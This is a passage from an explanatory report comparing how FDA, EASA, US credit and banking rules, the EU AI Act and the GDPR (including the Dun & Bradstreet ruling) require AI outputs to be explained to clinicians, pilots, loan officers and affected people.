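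Usability validation comes closer to one. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, manufacturers watch representative users carry out critical tasks, meaning those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, under realistic simulated conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one user in ten would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is

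1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

or 79%. For a mistake that one user in 20 would make, the chance is 54%. Fifteen people are enough to expose the commoner problems with a screen, but too few to measure how often users go wrong.

The usefulness of the validation also depends on which tasks the manufacturer counts as critical. If these are only opening the scan, finding the marked area and reading the label, a device can pass even when its users accept every false result. If users must also recognise false results, the validation becomes a small version of the planted-fault trial. Manufacturers have good reason to include this task, since a doctor who acts on a false result can seriously harm a patient.

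### Aviation: the cockpit and the inquiry

An AI system on an airliner might recommend an airport to divert to after an engine failure. The crew needs to know within seconds that the runway is long enough, that the fuel will last and that the weather report is 40 minutes old. An investigator examining the recommendation months later needs the software version, the sensor readings and the scores of the airports the system rejected. Giving the crew the investigator's material would slow them down.

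The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explainability for developers, certifiers and accident investigators from operational explainability, which serves pilots, air traffic controllers and other users while they work. Its machine-learning guidance has separate sections on explainability, working with AI and the operational design domain, which defines the conditions for which developers build and test a system. This definition supports boundary awareness because software can monitor some of those conditions and warn the crew when the aircraft leaves them.

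In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says users need information about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail suited to the operational context. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that a workable human role includes training, alerting, override and recovery.

These ideas are not yet binding rules on AI. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published its first proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025. The consultation lasted three months. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's plan to classify systems by how much authority they have and to adjust the evidence it requires to their effect on safety. The first proposal is generic, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence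 for Aviation* reports that EASA planned a second for 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Airlines and manufacturers will have no new duties under the framework until that process is complete.

Older rules already give pilots some protection. European certification standards for large aeroplanes require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene, and manufacturers demonstrate this partly by testing the equipment with pilots in simulators. These standards come close to requiring comprehension. Automation surprises still occur, because no certification trial can include every situation that arises in years of flying.

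European airline pilots also take a simulator check every six months, and an examiner could include a wrong AI recommendation in it. Loan officers and most doctors have no comparable check, so their regulators would have to create one.

### Credit: reasons for a refusal

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to tell the applicant the specific main reasons or how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score isn't specific enough. The requirement is meant to let applicants correct errors, teach them what lenders consider, and make discrimination harder to hide.

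The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a points-based score. The lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. In this invented example the pass mark is 165 points:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
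|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 95 |
| Current debts | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 33 |
| New credit | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 125 | 168 | 198 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 20 points for length of credit history when compared with people who just passed, and 35 points for payment history when compared with everyone. A lender could lawfully put either reason first, and both are faithful to the model. The applicant can't learn from either what would be enough to pass, since matching the people who just passed on length of history would add only 20 of the 40 points needed. The lender also doesn't have to describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may list just "length of credit history".

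A complex model makes choosing the reasons harder, because a factor may count differently for each applicant. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that the duty still applies to creditors who use AI or machine learning in any aspect of their credit decisions, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a later circular, on the proper use of the bureau's sample refusal forms, as part of the same withdrawal.

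The withdrawal left the statute and the regulation in force, and neither has an exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender that can't identify the reasons for a refusal is still in breach, as it was before 2022. The withdrawal removed the bureau's public statement of that position, which had made the lender's risk plain. Guidance from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

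### What the bank's own checkers look for

Bank regulators focus on a different audience, the specialists who validate a bank's models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other banking agencies, replaces guidance from 2011. The agencies also rescinded the 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

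Validation under this guidance has two main parts. In a review of conceptual soundness, validators check whether a model's design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose. In outcome analysis, they compare its predictions with what happened. Banking supervisors thus expect both kinds of check, without settling whether testing can replace explanation. A validator who reads the points model for home-equity credit might question a deduction for having few accounts, then check past loans to see whether such borrowers defaulted more often.

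The guidance has limited force. The three agencies that issued it expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as stating that departing from the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) adds that supervisors will still object if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out, and the Pentagon's test manual similarly leaves out generative systems. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit score but not the language model that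 drafts the refusal letter. The agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic models before deciding what to do.

Under these American rules, the applicant gets reasons and the validator gets the model's documentation, but the loan officer is entitled to neither. If the officer overrules an approval, the refusal notice must give the officer's own reasons, which puts some check on the officer. But the rules don't require the bank to check whether the officer overrules the right cases.

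A bank could use its existing records to check whether its officers had good reason to overrule the score's refusals. Suppose they approved 200 applicants to whom the score gave a 40% risk of default, and 50 defaulted. If the 40% figure was accurate for such applicants, about 80 would have defaulted had the officers chosen at random, so the officers apparently saw something in the files that the score didn't reflect. If 80 or more had defaulted, the bank should ask what the officers thought they were seeing. The method doesn't work for approvals that officers turned into refusals, because those applicants never got loans. The 2011 guidance recommended tracking overrides, but mainly as a sign that a model needed revision.

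### The AI Act's instructions and overseers

The EU's AI Act covers the loan officer's case. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it gives separate duties to the provider that develops such a system and the deployer that uses it. The bank is the deployer, and may also be the provider if it developed the system itself. The Act doesn't apply to systems for exclusively military use, so it would not cover the imagery analyst's.

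Article 13 covers what the provider gives the bank. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that state its intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, which is close to what a good model card contains. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". For a credit score, it is surely appropriate to report results for men and women, but the Act leaves the provider to decide that first.

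The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to the aims of comprehension and calibrated trust. Its weak point is the word "aware", because a loan officer may know about automation bias and still accept a wrong score. In the skin-lesion study, a general warning had little consistent effect on people's ratings. Permission to override a score also doesn't help an officer choose when to do so. Johannes Walter, a researcher interviewed in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people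 see human oversight as a "panacea" and notes that overseers' own judgement is sometimes poor.

Neither article prescribes a test with users. Providers of credit scores can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body. A trial in which loan officers judge old files containing known errors would be strong evidence under Article 14. A provider could also rely on a training slide about automation bias, which the article doesn't clearly rule out.

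### When the duties begin

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in one annex of the Act, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices.

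The duties apply to a credit score already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private bank could keep using an old score indefinitely without complying. This gives the bank a reason not to fix a flawed model, since a major repair would trigger the duties.

Since 27 July 2026, the European Commission has had to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. The requirements will apply to airlines only through the rules it adopts.

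The same regulation weakened the one duty towards users that already applies. Employers used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. The regulation does help with bias, because it lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct it. This allows a bank in the EU to carry out some of the audits that a loan officer who suspects bias would ask for.

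### A right for the person affected

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a "clear and meaningful" account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A borrower who is refused a loan qualifies, but a patient whose doctor relied on an AI-equipped scanner generally does not, because the right doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only as regulated products.

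Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the rules that make a credit score high-risk are among those that don't apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that no system triggers the right until then. It could also cite the exemption for systems already on the market. Applicants have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which has applied since 2018.

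### Why a formula isn't an explanation

In the leading case under the GDPR, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the agency had reached its result. The agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed implied very good credit standing, although the operator had refused CK for poor credit.

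An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was inadequate. The Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a year's worth of other people's scores, so that CK could check the formula against them. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires.

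In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union derives what a company must explain from the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR lets people express their view of a purely automated decision and contest it, and they can't do so properly unless they understand the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. The court suggests that telling the person affected how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, may be enough.

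The ruling requires explanations to be both faithful and easy to understand, although suppliers tend to sacrifice one for the other. A formula would have been faithful but useless to CK, while "equal weighting" was easy to understand but couldn't account for the refusal. The court held that the agency must explain the difference between the score it disclosed and the one that led to the refusal.

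A person who receives a simple account usually can't check that it is true, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this. Under the court's ruling, a company that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must show the disputed material to a regulator or court. That body decides how much the person may see, and it can test whether the plain explanation matches the expert's formula. A country can't exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance, as Austrian law generally did.

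The GDPR's protection also depends on how much the loan officer relies on the score. It covers decisions made solely by automated means, but the same court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The applicant therefore probably has the GDPR right if the officer nearly always follows the score, but may lose it if the officer weighs each file independently. Article 86 can fill that gap because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output and applies where no other EU law gives the same right.

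### The regimes compared

| Rule | Audience | Aim | Proof required | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's condition for exempt software | Clinicians | Review advice without relying mainly on it | No test with clinicians | In force |
| FDA's usability guidance for devices | Clinicians and other users | Use the device safely | Representative users perform critical tasks | Current, non-binding |
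| EASA's AI framework | Crews and controllers; separately, developers and investigators | Safe operation; certification and inquiry | Evidence in proportion to authority and safety impact | Proposed |
| US refusal notices | Refused applicants | Correct errors, learn, expose discrimination | Specific and accurate reasons; no test of understanding | In force |
| US model-risk guidance | Bank validators | Sound models | Conceptual review and outcome analysis | Current, non-binding |
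| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and overseers | Interpret, question and override outputs | Compliance assessment, usually the provider's own for credit scores | From December 2027 for credit, August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by listed uses | Understand the decision and the system's part in it | None specified | Formally applies; practical effect uncertain |
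| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | People subject to automated decisions | Contest the decision | A regulator or court can check the explanation | In force |

Only the usability guidance clearly calls for watching users at work, and it was written for devices in general. The duties with the strongest legal force mostly benefit people who don't operate the system.

### Paperwork, or a way to object

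A sceptic could conclude that most of these duties produce little more than documents. A bank can send every refused applicant a notice with four stock phrases, and a provider can fill in each heading under Article 13, but no official checks whether anyone understood. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without clear guidelines the article could become "a purely formal obligation". The Austrian case also supports the sceptic, since CK was still in court more than five years after winning the first ruling.

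The objection is strong against Articles 13 and 14, which are meant to improve how people use the system. Instructions that don't change what loan officers do have failed. Reasons given to a refused applicant have another purpose, which the reliance experiments did not measure. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what a person needs to see depends on the right they want to exercise. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see the factors used in the decision.

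Reasons for a decision can be useful even when they do not improve anyone's reliance on a score. In an invented example, a bank refuses loans to 1,000 people, 50 of them because of a factual mistake in the file, such as another person's missed payments. The notices are specific enough for 20 of the 50 to recognise the mistake, whereas a notice reading "insufficient score" would have given them nothing to check. Ten complain, and the bank corrects eight of their files and grants those applicants the loans they were entitled to. The officers are no better at judging the score than before, and only 0.8% of the bank's refusals have changed, so an experiment on reliance would probably miss the benefit to these eight people.

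Contesting a decision works best against this sort of error, because correcting the file doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the model. It works less well if the facts are right and the model is wrong. An applicant from a women's college may suspect bias but can't prove it from one refusal, and an officer who relies heavily on the score may apply it again. BEUC wants to connect the right to an explanation with the right to complain to a regulator, which can examine many cases. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. That would help people who don't know they can ask, but it would create much more paperwork.

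Complaints also correct errors in only one direction. A refused borrower has a reason to object, while someone who receives a loan they can't repay usually doesn't, at least at first. A bank that used complaints as its main check on a score would hear almost nothing about wrongful approvals, so it needs outcome analysis to find them.

Regulators could also test whether explanations help people contest decisions, although none of these regimes requires such a test. They could give volunteers an applicant's true details and a refusal notice based on a file with one planted mistake, then count how many find the mistake and can say what to send the bank to correct it. If hardly anyone can, the notice does little to help applicants contest a refusal, even if it describes the model accurately.
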